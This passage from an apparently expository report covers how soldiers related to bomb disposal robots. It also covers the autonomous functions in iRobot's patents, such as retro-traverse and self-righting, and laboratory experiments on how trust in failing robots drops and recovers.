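Other participants thought of the robot as part of the operator. David, an Army sergeant, called it "an extension of my hands". Simon claimed, partly as a joke, that you could tell the operator's attitudes from how the robot worked. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington article by Armstrong, adds that technical faults frustrated some operators because the faults reflected badly on them.

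Carpenter asked Jed, who had sat on a military equipment review committee, to design the perfect bomb disposal robot. He wanted a full human avatar, saying "it would be me with remote control". He would have added some bionic strength, but he didn't ask for a robot that could make decisions. This is only one man's view, but Mangolds of Foster-Miller also had the impression that users wanted more control.

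### When a robot was lost

Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, told Carpenter about a friend in Iraq whose robot was working on a bomb when the bomb went off. The team brought the pieces back to base. The next day there was a sign outside with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Ben laughed as he told the story. He also said there was a real sense of loss when something happened to a robot, though nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded.

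Jed said he was angry that somebody had blown up his robot, partly because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He also felt a little melancholy about the machine, which he called a "poor little fella" that had "given its life" for him. But he was happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not the crew.

Psychologists use "attachment" for something more demanding than this. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, complain that robotics researchers have borrowed the word without its criteria. They go back to Mary Ainsworth, a founder of attachment research, who listed five marks of an affectional bond:

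- It persists.
- It is specific to one figure, whom no other can replace.
- It matters emotionally.
- The person wants to stay close to the figure.
- Unwanted separation causes distress.

Ainsworth calls such a bond an attachment only if the person also turns to the figure for security and comfort and uses it as a base for exploring.

The crews' reports give little evidence of attachment by the criteria on this list. Connor said of Danielle that "obviously she needed to be replaced". Brady didn't think he would miss any specific robot, because the unit had extras. If the story is accurate, the soldier who refused a substitute for Scooby Doo would meet the requirement that no other figure will do. The robots made their crews safer by keeping people away from the bomb, which isn't the same as comforting a frightened person. Khan and Blagrove would also want a test in which someone chooses between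 the familiar partner and an alternative, which an interview can't provide. Some crew members were certainly attached to their robots in the everyday sense that they were fond of them.

### Would a crew protect its robot?

People often worry that soldiers who love their robots will refuse to risk them. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out that soldiers who came to value a machine above human life, including their own, would defeat much of the purpose of having it.

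Carpenter's study is often cited in support of this worry, but her participants said that the chance of losing a robot had no effect on whether they sent it. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said that robots were used because "they're expendable". *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) nevertheless cites the dissertation for the possibility that soldiers might put themselves in danger to save a robot. Carpenter herself told Armstrong, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it goes beyond what the crews had told her.

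Their denials aren't conclusive either, because people often fail to notice what sways them, and a bomb technician has professional reasons not to admit hesitating over a machine. Standard procedure also called for sending a robot first, so feelings had little chance to make a visible difference. If affection had any influence, it would more likely show in smaller choices, such as which of two robots to send or how long to keep trying a safer angle.

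Asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, Brady said "yes and no". If nobody knew what pulling on something would do, he would send the robot, since losing it was much better than losing a person. But some robots had looser controls than others, and after four months with one he didn't want to "learn a whole new robot". Wade, an Army National Guard staff sergeant, kept his robot Fido clean, charged and safely stowed because if something happened to it, "it was your turn".

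To illustrate Brady's reluctance with invented numbers, suppose a person has to walk up to the bomb on 5% of jobs with a familiar robot and on 10% with a new one, and that learning the new one takes 40 jobs. Losing the familiar robot then means two extra walks. If a device has a 50% chance of destroying the robot, sending it means one extra walk on average, spread over later jobs. Keeping the robot back also means one walk, but to a device that may well explode. Brady's motive is therefore a good reason to look after the robot, and to send a spare if there is one, but a poor reason to send a person.

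### Experiments on sacrificing robots

Researchers have studied in the laboratory whether people will spare a robot they think of as human-like. The study that made headlines was led by Sari Nijssen of Radboud University and Markus Paulus of LMU Munich. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes scenarios in which participants could save a group of injured people by putting one individual at risk. That individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical robot. Some participants first read a story that portrayed the robot as compassionate, or as having thoughts and experiences of its own.

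The more human the robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it. Many who had read about its emotional qualities said they would let the injured people come to harm instead. LMU's announcement gives no figure for "many", no sample size and no effect size. According to the summary of the finding in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people were less likely to sacrifice the robot when they attributed emotional states to it.

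Schömbs and colleagues explain that participants had to act to sacrifice the robot. If they did nothing, the robot was unharmed and the group died. Many people dislike causing harm by their own action, which could account for some of the refusals. That dislike can't explain why participants refused more often when the robot was more humanlike, because the choice had the same structure each time. But the overall willingness to let people die is hard to generalize to bomb disposal, because crews there send the robot routinely and would have to depart from procedure to spare it.

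In an experiment closer to military work, James Wen of the US Air Force Academy and colleagues had teams act over time in a simulation, some with a robot that had a personality and others with a plain one. Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to risk its destruction, according to the University of South Australia (2019), where one of the researchers worked. They accepted more work and more personal risk, but their overall results were similar to those of the other teams.

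The announcement doesn't say how often teams with the plain robot endangered it. If they did so half the time, "12% less likely" could mean a rate of 44% for the other teams, or 38% if the figure refers to percentage points. The personal risk was also simulated, and people may be braver when nothing can hurt them. *Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), the research paper itself, calls the results preliminary. They are still the best evidence that sympathy can change how people use a robot during a task, not just how they answer a question about it.

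Other experiments make the effect look less dependable. In one that Schömbs and colleagues review, people hesitated longer before hitting a robot toy with a mallet if they had heard a personal story about it. But in another, where participants could donate money toward a robot's repair, they gave more when the researchers described the robot in technical terms than in friendly ones. This was probably because the friendly description didn't make clear what the repair was for. When the researchers repeated the experiment and explained the repair's practical value, participants gave slightly more after the friendly description.

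Schömbs and colleagues ran their own online test with 180 people in four groups of 45. Half worked with Pepper, a robot with a human-like shape, and half with Panda, an industrial arm. For each robot, half the participants read that it was called Charlie, was always friendly and had recently enjoyed board games with its robot friends. The other half read technical specifications. Participants then followed the robot's instructions for a task, and afterwards could sign a petition for it, write in its guestbook or leave. Neither the robot's looks nor the description made a significant difference to empathy or to this choice. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that a person's general tendency to see human qualities in things might matter more.

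The failure to find an effect is only moderately informative. With a sample of 180, the experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth. Charlie was also not in any danger, so the experiment measured kindness to a robot more than readiness to protect it.

None of these experiments put a trained bomb disposal crew in charge of a robot it had used for months, with a real person as the alternative. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2022) wrote in *Saving Private Robot*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, that nobody had yet systematically investigated the psychology of soldiers working with robots on the battlefield. They argue that soldiers' habit of treating machines as human-like is hard to prevent and needn't do harm. Carpenter's interviews are consistent with that. Her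 participants gave human names and genders to tracked machines that looked nothing like people, so plainer designs wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

### What the crews trusted

Aaron, a 31-year-old Army staff sergeant, dismissed the idea that soldiers form emotional bonds with robots. "If we felt anything towards the robot, it would be anger and frustration," he told Carpenter. His robots often lost radio contact. Sometimes one would suddenly start spinning in circles while driving toward a bomb, and he had no idea why, except that it "just happens to robots occasionally".

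Worries about reliability recur in the interviews. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing contact with the robot for two or three seconds and being completely disoriented when the picture came back. She had learned to take a breath, turn the cameras until she knew where the robot was, and start again. Mino, an Air Force technical sergeant, had worked with a robot that would run out of battery or swerve out of control and hit the wall. He "never had a lot of confidence in it" for a real situation.

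These complaints are better evidence about trust than the names and funerals, because they concern what operators expected the robot to do when something was at stake. They also show that the same person could feel both affection and distrust. Brady, who called his Talon "honey", was ready to send it to pull on something that might blow it up. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said he liked robots "a lot", because without one he would have to put on the bomb suit himself, but he also listed what went wrong with them. They lost their connection or got stuck, and sometimes the tube for setting off an explosive charge became so tangled in the robot that somebody had to walk down and free it.

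Operators could depend on a robot every day without fully trusting it, because the alternative was much worse. They could also work around many of its faults. Some crews duct-taped tools to the claw when the robot lacked what they needed. Others warned that technicians who relied too heavily on robots would lose practice in solving problems without them. For Simon, everything came back to training, which included the lesson that "you have to know what the robot's limitations are".

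This trust was highly specific, in Lee and See's terms, and some of it applied to a single machine. Brady knew how loose the controls were on the robot he had used for four months, which would have been little help with another one. The trust was also mostly in the radio, the batteries, the tracks and the arm, because the operator made nearly all the decisions and rarely had to ask whether the robot's decisions were sound. Four months with Elly would have taught Brady when a Talon was about to tip over or lose its signal, but not whether software could distinguish a shell from a rock.

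Jeremy, one of the two technicians who checked Carpenter's findings before she finished, asked her to change a remark from his interview. He had said of robots that "you always have problems with them", and after reading it back he wanted "can" instead of "always".

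## The first functions handed to the robot, 2007 to 2026

When Carpenter's crews complained in 2011 of lost radio contact and stuck robots, iRobot had already spent about five years designing software for such problems. The patent *Autonomous Behaviors for a Remote Vehicle* (Phillips, Powers and colleagues, 2013) describes a dozen tasks that a robot could do by itself. It continues an application that iRobot filed in July 2007. The inventors wanted to simplify remote control, which required many knobs and joysticks and a lot of training.

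A patent describes a method but doesn't show that it works well or that any crew had it. Several of these functions took years to reach crews, if they did at all.

### How the software and the operator share the motors

Two functions may need the same motors at the same moment. Phillips and colleagues resolve these conflicts with a program called the arbiter. When the operator presses the button for climbing stairs, the robot's computer first checks that the function suits the robot's current state. (It would reject a request for extra speed on a staircase, for example, and alert the operator.) The stair-climbing software then requests control of the tracks from the arbiter, which gives control to the requesting function with the highest priority. The others repeat their requests until the motors are free. Even after the stair-climbing software gains control, the robot doesn't start climbing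 until the operator has marked the staircase on the screen. It stops when its tilt sensor shows that it is level again.

In the patent's sample ranking, the operator's steering ranks above click-to-drive, click-to-grip and stair climbing, so taking the joystick ends any of them. But it ranks below obstacle avoidance, self-righting and retro-traverse, so an operator who wants to drive right up to something has to switch obstacle avoidance off first. The patent illustrates the ranking with a bomb on a staircase, a strange example for a bomb disposal robot, which has to get within reach of the bomb to work on it. A sensor detects the bomb, obstacle avoidance takes control of the motors from stair climbing, and the robot drives away.

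*Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, a companion patent that goes back to 2008 and is available on the legal website Justia, describes a more flexible scheme in iRobot's Aware 2 software. The software generates many possible movements, partly at random, and predicts where each would take the robot over the next few moments. Every active function then scores the results. In an invented example, driving straight for home might earn 10 points for progress but lose 50 for a predicted collision, while veering left earns 7 and hits nothing. The robot would veer left and still head roughly home. Under a strict ranking, obstacle avoidance would have taken sole control of the motors and ignored the route.

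### Getting upright, holding course and reaching for things

A PackBot has two flippers at the front of its body, short tracked arms that can turn in a full circle. To right itself, the robot swings the flippers down and away from its body, lifts the body on them, and keeps turning them until it topples onto its tracks. Field, Weatherwax and colleagues (2015) add in *Mobile robot and method of operating thereof*, an iRobot patent filed in 2011, that the robot may first have to move its other arms to keep its centre of gravity within the flippers' reach.

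The operator can start this manoeuvre by command or set it to start automatically when the sensors show that the robot is upside down. Phillips and colleagues see an advantage in the automatic setting, because an overturned robot may be lying on its antennas and unable to receive a command.

The flippers were older than the patents. Aylward notes that a PackBot of 2007 could flip itself over and keep rolling, and NASA had called the robot a self-righting platform in an article on its use in Afghanistan. Both descriptions could also fit a robot whose operator controlled the flippers manually. The patents add software that detects a fall and carries out the movements to right the robot.

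When a rock knocks the robot sideways, heading hold keeps it on the bearing the operator chose. Without it, the operator has to notice the swerve in delayed video and correct it. With Army funding, Yamauchi, an iRobot researcher, worked on a similar control for small tracked robots crossing rough ground at high speed.

Delay makes steering by video hard even on smooth ground. Suppose the robot is turning right at 10 degrees a second, the picture is two seconds old, and the operator sees the target 15 degrees to the right. The robot has already turned 20 degrees since the camera took that picture, so turning another 15 would leave it pointing 20 degrees too far right. The cruise control in the companion patent removes this error by calculating the new heading from the direction the robot was facing when the camera took the picture. It also stops the robot if the link drops.

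Preset poses move the whole robot into a standard position at the press of a button. In the "prairie dog" pose, the body rears up on the flippers at about 55 degrees and the neck lifts the camera. The software moves the robot through intermediate positions so that it doesn't fall over or hit itself. Because sudden movement next to a bomb is dangerous, the operator has to press an arming button before the pose buttons will work.

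Other software lets the operator move the gripper without thinking about each joint. The operator centres an object on the screen and pushes the stick forward, and the software works out which joints have to turn. It also rotates the command by the camera's angle relative to the robot's body, so that the gripper moves in the direction the camera is facing. Without this correction, if the camera had turned 90 degrees to the left, pushing the stick forward would send the gripper toward the front of the robot, which would look like a move to the right on the screen.

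The software also keeps a geometric model of the robot and changes the gripper's path if the arm is about to hit the chassis. According to the companion patent, the gripper may then depart from the path the operator intended. This could be dangerous near a tripwire.

Click-to-drive goes further, because the operator chooses only the destination. The operator marks the same spot in the pictures from two cameras, and the software uses the two lines of sight to calculate its position on the ground. The robot then drives there. Click-to-grip locates an object the same way and moves the gripper toward it, but in the standard version the gripper covers only half the estimated distance and then stops. The operator can adjust the gripper's position and click again.

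Stopping halfway protects against bad distance estimates. If an object is 60 centimetres away and the software estimates 80, a full advance would carry the gripper 20 centimetres too far, possibly into a bomb. Moving half the estimated distance, 40 centimetres, leaves a gap of 20. The gripper would overshoot only if the estimate were more than double the true distance. With perfect estimates, three clicks would reduce the gap from 60 centimetres to 30, 15 and then 7.5, and the operator could look again before each move. Phillips and colleagues also describe a faster version that covers the whole distance at once, without letting the operator check partway.

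### Driving back along the recorded path

To prepare for retro-traverse, the robot's computer records waypoints while the robot is moving, each consisting of a position and the time. It adds a waypoint only if enough time has passed and the robot has moved far enough since the last one, so a robot that sits in front of a suspicious car for ten minutes doesn't fill the list with copies of the same position.

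The operator can order the return, or it can start automatically when the robot has received no control signal for a set time. Field and colleagues give 60 seconds as an example. The companion patent would also let the return start when the link is poor but not lost, as measured by signal strength or the share of data packets that go missing.

The robot then follows the waypoints in reverse order. It steers toward a point about a metre ahead on the path, which smooths the corners. The software shortens that distance wherever the robot would otherwise stray too far from a waypoint. After each short stretch, the robot checks for a signal. As soon as a command gets through, the return ends and the operator resumes driving.

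The computer keeps recording waypoints during the return, which complicates the next one. Phillips and colleagues have it log when each return begins and ends, then ignore waypoints from those periods the next time. In their example, the robot moves along a single line. It drives out until just after time 8, returns from 8.1 to 12, drives out again until 18, returns until 26, and then sets out a third time.

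| Time of waypoint | What the robot was doing | Used in the return that starts at 18? | Used in a later return, after 36? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting out | Yes | Yes |
| 3 (A) | Driving out | Yes | Yes |
| 7 (B) | Driving out | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Returning | No | No |
| 11 | Returning | No | No |
| 17 (C) | Driving out again | Yes | Yes |
| 36 (D) | Driving out a third time | Not yet recorded | Yes |

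At time 18, the full list of recorded points, newest first, is 17, 11, 9, 7, 3, 0. The computer removes 11 and 9, which fall between 8.1 and 12, and the robot follows 17, 7, 3, 0 home. If the computer had kept them, the robot would have driven most of the way back from C, turned round, and gone out again to B before coming home. On a third return, the computer would also remove everything recorded between 18 and 26, and the robot would follow 36, 17, 7, 3, 0.

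This rule is enough when the robot only goes back and forth along one line. But if it backed up past B and A to a crossroads, and the operator then sent it down a different street to C, the shortened list would still lead it from C directly to B, over ground it had never driven and perhaps into a building. Field and colleagues' software handles this case better by deleting each stretch of the path as the robot retraces it, so the record always holds one continuous route from the start to wherever the robot is.

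The robot also has to track its position. The companion patent gives an accuracy of two to four metres for satellite positioning, which is good enough in a field but not for finding a doorway. Without a satellite signal, the robot relies on counting the turns of its tracks and on motion sensors whose heading reading drifts by up to a degree a minute. After five minutes the heading could be off by five degrees, which would put the robot more than four metres to one side over a straight run of 50 metres.

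### Which functions the crews had

In February, iRobot (2012) announced that its 100th US patent protected retro-traverse, a feature of the User Assist Package, an add-on for the PackBot. According to Route Fifty, the add-on came on a rugged solid-state drive that fitted under the robot. If a PackBot with the add-on lost its link, it drove back until it regained contact, if necessary all the way to its starting point, instead of stopping.

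The best figure for how many robots received the add-on comes from iRobot (2012), which announced in July a $7.7 million order from the US Navy to upgrade 248 robots already in service. The company expected to finish deliveries by November. The order came to about $31,000 per robot, which paid for the add-on, new software, a wide-angle camera and a thermal camera. The add-on provided satellite mapping, self-righting, retro-traverse and heading hold. iRobot had delivered more than 4,500 robots by then, so the order covered between 5 and 6% of them, although the 4,500 included other models and robots for civilian customers. The crews weren't necessarily all in the Navy, because a Navy office originally bought bomb disposal robots for all four services, according to Defense Industry Daily.

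More robots may have had the software than the order suggests. Kessner's late 2010 report in Defense Daily quotes Tim Trainer of iRobot saying that Aware 2 already included self-righting and retro-traverse. The Army had just ordered $14 million worth of that software and spare parts. But iRobot's Joseph Dyer still described such functions as the next phase that year, so probably few crews, if any, were using them.

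None of these figures measures how many crews used the functions. AFCEA reported that the new hardware was plug-and-play, so a team could also remove it. Field and colleagues describe a screen where the operator chooses which functions run if the link fails, so a robot could have the software installed but retro-traverse switched off.

The typical robot had changed little by 2014, two years after the Navy's order. That year, in *Enabling Semi-Autonomous Manipulation on iRobot's PackBot*, Gwozdz, Morin and Mowris called the PackBot "a fully teleoperated robot", although they knew that navigation packages were on sale for it. They were undergraduates at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and iRobot sponsored their project. Apart from a few preset poses, the operator still worked the arm by hand.

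The students built their own version of click-to-grip. They mounted a 3D sensor on a PackBot and wrote software to recognise cylinders, mark in green the ones the gripper could grasp, and reach for whichever one the operator clicked. Seven years after iRobot applied to patent the idea, they presented this as a proof of concept that needed more work before the company could sell it.

They had a good argument for automating something, though. They cite Casper and Murphy's study of the robots that searched the World Trade Center site in 2001. The operators spent 54% of their time working out where the arm was, what faults the robot had and whether it could still move. Losing radio contact also made them much less confident in what the robots could do.

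A different kind of assistance had reached bomb disposal crews much faster. Around 2005 John Parmentola, the Army's director of research and laboratory management, thought of putting a sensor called Fido on a robot. Fido detects traces of explosive in the air, and the operator sees the result on a display. In Aylward's article, Parmentola recalls that the Army and its contractors finished and tested a prototype in 90 days, then sent four robots to Iraq. The Army eventually bought more than 200.

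The operator still did all the driving, but a machine was now giving an opinion on whether there was a bomb.

### Moving when nobody can see or stop it

With retro-traverse, the operator can no longer count on a PackBot staying put when it loses its link. If the robot stops, everyone knows roughly where it is. If it drives back, it is moving while nobody can see through its cameras or command it. When the SWORDS gun robots moved without an order, engineers treated it as a fault. Retro-traverse is designed to move the robot without an order, but a soldier who meets it in an alley can't easily tell whether the movement is intended or a fault.

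The return trip should usually be short, because if the robot stops soon after its commands cease, it is only a few metres past the last place with a signal. The trip is longer when a jammer, a damaged antenna or something else other than distance has broken the link, because going back those few metres doesn't restore it.

A long return could go wrong in several ways. The street may have changed since the robot drove out, and iRobot didn't advertise obstacle avoidance as a feature of the 2012 package. In 2010, Trainer had described collision avoidance as still in development. A robot that loses its link while holding a shell might also carry the shell back toward the crew.

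Field and colleagues evidently anticipated something like this. Their operator can mark areas on the map, around the control station or anywhere else, that the robot may not enter while returning. The robot can also stop once it comes within a set distance of the operator, and another setting turns off all the assist functions near people. These are sensible precautions, but the operator has to draw the areas in advance, so they won't protect a patrol that has since moved out of them.

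Once the operator has ticked the box and drawn the areas, nobody can refuse the trip itself. That is still worth accepting when the alternative is sending a person out under fire to fetch the robot.

Better radios are another way to avoid that walk, and they leave the operator in control throughout. The U.S. Army's *iRobot mission rolls to Tobyhanna Army Depot* describes engineers at a Pennsylvania depot extending the radio range of two iRobot models in 2012, in response to an urgent request from the forces for better communications.

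### Overturned robots and newer models

Self-righting was still a research subject three years after the PackBot upgrade. The U.S. Army's *Army Researchers Developing Self-righting for Robots* (2015) describes the work of Chad Kessens, an engineer at the Army Research Laboratory. Kessens had attended the Army's course on finding roadside bombs and learned from soldiers that robots "turn over surprisingly often". In a demonstration, he laid a bomb disposal robot on its back on a sloping sheet of plywood. A colleague started a sequence of instructions, and the robot righted itself within seconds.

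One soldier told Kessens about an operator who spent 20 minutes at the controls trying to turn a robot over, then left the safety of the vehicle to get it. Kessens said the operator did this because he "valued his robot so much". The story is some evidence against the assurances Carpenter heard that robots were expendable, but it is second-hand, and the operator may simply have needed a robot for the next bomb. Whatever the motive, a robot that can right itself removes the temptation to leave the vehicle. The article also calls the overturned machine "an autonomous robot", although the problem was that the operator had to do everything.

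By January 2018, according to Aylward, the Army was planning to replace its many kinds of robot with three main models. The Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, a 164-pound tracked robot, was to replace the Talon. Endeavor Robotics, formerly iRobot's military division, had won the contract, worth $100 million with an option for $58 million more. The Common Robotic System (Individual) would weigh at most 25 pounds so a soldier could carry it in a pack. The Common Robotic System (Heavy) might reach 1,000 pounds because the Army wanted it to deal with car bombs. The Navy's Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS) also relied on common interfaces, so parts from different makers would work together.

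The main purpose of the Army's plan was to save money and make robots easier to maintain and learn. A government-owned standard defines how the parts of each robot communicate, and the Army can load better software without buying a new machine. This should spare operators who change units from starting again on an unfamiliar robot. Much of what Brady learned in four months with his Talon would carry over to the next robot of the same model. But an update could change what a familiar robot does by itself without changing how it looks, and some of the operator's experience would then be out of date.

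Some newer robots are more capable without being more autonomous. The British Army's T7 has haptic feedback, which lets operators feel through the hand control what the arm is touching. This helps the operator handle the bomb better, whereas click-to-grip has the robot do part of the handling.

Legged robots such as Spot need more automation because nobody could place four feet by remote control. The operator chooses a direction, and software does the stepping and balancing. With its optional arm, Spot can also pick up an object the operator taps on a tablet, much as iRobot proposed in 2007.

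In 2025 and 2026 the best-established functions on bomb disposal robots were those that control the robot's own body, such as keeping balance, getting upright, holding a course, taking up a pose and returning after a lost link, though not every robot has all of them. Some robots can pick up an object the operator clicks on, but making a bomb safe requires much more than that. On the robots described here, a person still decides which wire to pull, where to put the charge and when to fire. Larger military vehicles, which mostly have to follow a route, can do more of their own driving.

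### Drift or plan?

The record of the manufacturer and its customers suggests that they handed the operator's work to the robot deliberately. iRobot (2010) advertised the Army's software order as preparing the fleet for upgrades as "autonomous capabilities increase". Defense Media Network's *iRobot Expands and Enhances Robotic Systems* reports that Trainer told a conference in 2012 that the company would work to "relieve the 1-to-1 tele-operation", so that soldiers could concentrate on their mission. The announcement of the Navy's order that summer named the functions being handed to the robot.

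It is less clear that the crews asked for autonomy. The urgent request that led to the work at Tobyhanna was for better communications. Parmentola admits that he found the technology for the Fido robot first and then looked for an Army document that stated a need for it. He found one from a school that wanted a way to inspect the undersides of vehicles, and the school was happy to be offered more. However, a Navy official told AFCEA that self-righting mattered to bomb disposal technicians because it would help keep them out of danger, which fits what crews had said about going out to free their robots.

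The rules for supervision more likely developed gradually, without a deliberate plan. In its two 2012 announcements, iRobot explained how the add-on reduces the operator's workload and exposure to danger, but did not mention keep-out areas or say who is responsible for a robot that is driving itself home. The company had planned the functions years ahead, but a crew could have received them as one more box to plug in under the chassis, with the setting for unsupervised movement somewhere in a menu. How often operators left that setting on, and whether anyone had told them what it did, would be better evidence of their trust than the number of boxes the Navy bought.

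## Experiments on when people trust a machine that can fail

In a laboratory, researchers can make a robot fail on purpose and record every time a person switches its autonomy on or off. These records are much better evidence of reliance than purchase orders. But most participants are students or members of the public, usually with no more than a few dollars at stake.

### Driving a robot that takes wrong turns

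In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave participants a task close to an operator's job. Participants took a real robot through a slalom course as fast as they could, passing each gate on the correct side, and tried not to hit anything. *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013) describes the two modes they could switch between: an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which the participant drove with some protection from the software. Other tasks kept participants so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time.

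The researchers programmed the robot to turn the wrong way at some gates. It became unreliable early, midway or late, depending on the run. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty.

The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. When the researchers compared many possible influences on trust, including features of the robot, the person and the run, they found that trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance. Some of the bomb disposal operators Carpenter interviewed also confused the robot's performance with their own, feeling that its faults reflected badly on them.

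Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, went back to the same data and counted the switches.

| When the robot became unreliable | All switches | Switches prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 |
| Middle | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

Warnings prompted only 39 of the 400 mode switches. People evidently made the rest for other reasons, perhaps a tight gap or a free moment between tasks, so taking over from the robot is not always a sign of distrust.

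Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up trusted the robot less but spent more of the run in autonomous mode. The correlations were −0.40 and +0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people can't tell a failing robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation is that the robot took its programmed wrong turns in autonomous mode, so anyone who stayed in that mode would hear more warnings. Under either explanation, busy participants kept using a function they didn't much trust.

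Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured it while people were still driving. They found that trust was slow to change, and that people lost trust when the robot failed early, a loss the questionnaire missed.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Trust starts at 100. Each wrong turn reduces it by a fifth, and each correct turn restores a fifth of the gap between its current level and 100. The run has ten gates, and the robot turns the wrong way at one of them.

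| Wrong turn at | Trust just afterwards | Trust at the end | Average loss over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 2 | 80 | 97 | 8.7 |
| Gate 9 | 80 | 84 | 3.6 |

The early error reduced trust more than twice as much as the late one over the whole run, but a questionnaire at the end would make the late error look much worse. The operator decides during the run whether to take over, so what matters is their trust at that moment.

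The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how people divided the driving between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. Operators can therefore change how they rely on a robot without trusting it any more or less.

According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, feedback on the robot's status could raise trust but gave the operator more work. Operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, according to the report. This is worrying for anyone who drives by camera, because an operator who sees little of the street will miss many of the robot's mistakes.

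These experiments are the best laboratory match for a bomb disposal operator's work because participants used a real robot and chose when to let it drive. The main difference is that a wrong turn led only to a penalty for participants, while in bomb disposal it could destroy the robot or kill someone.

In a smaller study of their own, Mason and colleagues had twelve people steer a small robot through mazes taped onto tarpaulins. Participants walked beside the robot and its screen showed them which way to go. An experimenter secretly chose the directions, some of which led the long way round or into a dead end. Participants disregarded only 38 of 514 directions, although the mazes were simple enough to solve by eye.

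Participants' trust in the robot fell after it gave bad directions and rose again when it gave good ones, but nobody repeated the perfect ratings of 10 that several people had given after the first run. With only 12 participants, the fall was not statistically significant. Following a bad direction had only minor consequences, so people had little reason to check the robot's directions.

### Trust after an error

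In 2019, Julia Wright and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a study in which participants watched a simulation of soldiers on a training course with a small ground robot called the Autonomous Squad Member. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing.

After seeing an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable, even if it made no further mistakes. The ratings slowly improved, but participants still trusted the robot less, and were less sure of their own assessments, than people who had never seen an error. Having the robot show the reasoning behind its decisions didn't help much. The scenario was military, but participants only watched and judged the robot and didn't have to send it anywhere or retrieve it.

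Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured perceived reliability with bets as well as ratings. Their 326 online participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet on either the robot or a coin toss and said how confident they were. They lost $2 of their pay if they bet wrong. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in betting on the coin) to +5 (very confident in betting on the robot).

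The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. The table gives the average change in the score after that video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze before picking up the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
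| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded without failing | | +1.31 |

The clumsy push reduced trust the most, while throwing away the wrong object reduced it little. Some participants gave the robot credit for showing it could pick things up, and 42% of those who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. The ranking is tentative because, after the researchers corrected for running several tests, the differences between the failures narrowly missed their threshold for strong evidence.

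Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had shown only a failure now averaged 3.88, higher than before they had seen the robot. The others averaged 4.58.

Trust seemed to recover quickly in the 2026 study but not in the 2019 one, partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Violette and colleagues emphasise recovery relative to each person's first, uninformed bet. Wright's team compared people who had seen an error with people who hadn't. By that comparison, the 2026 study also found lasting damage, a gap of 0.70 (3.88 versus 4.58).

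The coin was also a low standard. An observer with no other information can estimate the chance of another success as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. After one failure the estimate is 1/3, so the coin is the better bet, but two further successes raise it to 3/5, which favours the robot. Someone who has seen three successes and no failure gets 4/5. The bettors' behaviour roughly fits this calculation, including the remaining gap. A 3/5 chance of success is better than a coin toss, but too low for any crew to want a robot to lift a live shell.

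The tasks differed too. The arm repeated one simple job in the same place, so a success was direct evidence that the problem had gone away. The squad's robot met various events, and handling one correctly didn't prove that it would handle the next. This difference in tasks may account for much of the difference in results, although neither experiment tested that.

How long the machine was unreliable probably matters as well, since one dropped bottle is a much milder failure than a long period of bad advice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in an image with advice from a machine whose reliability changed over 300 trials. They concluded that trust is hard to recover once someone has used an unreliable system.

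*A matter of consequences* reports two studies, one in which 154 people responded to an interactive story about a robot and one in which six people dealt with a real robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors harmed trust more when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) reports that Desai and colleagues found much the same about timing.

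Studies agree less on which failures people consider most severe. The 54 participants in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) worked with a robot on a physical task and ranked its planning and grasping failures as about equally severe, and freezing as less severe. But Violette's viewers reacted badly to freezing, perhaps because the robot in their video gave up without finishing the job.

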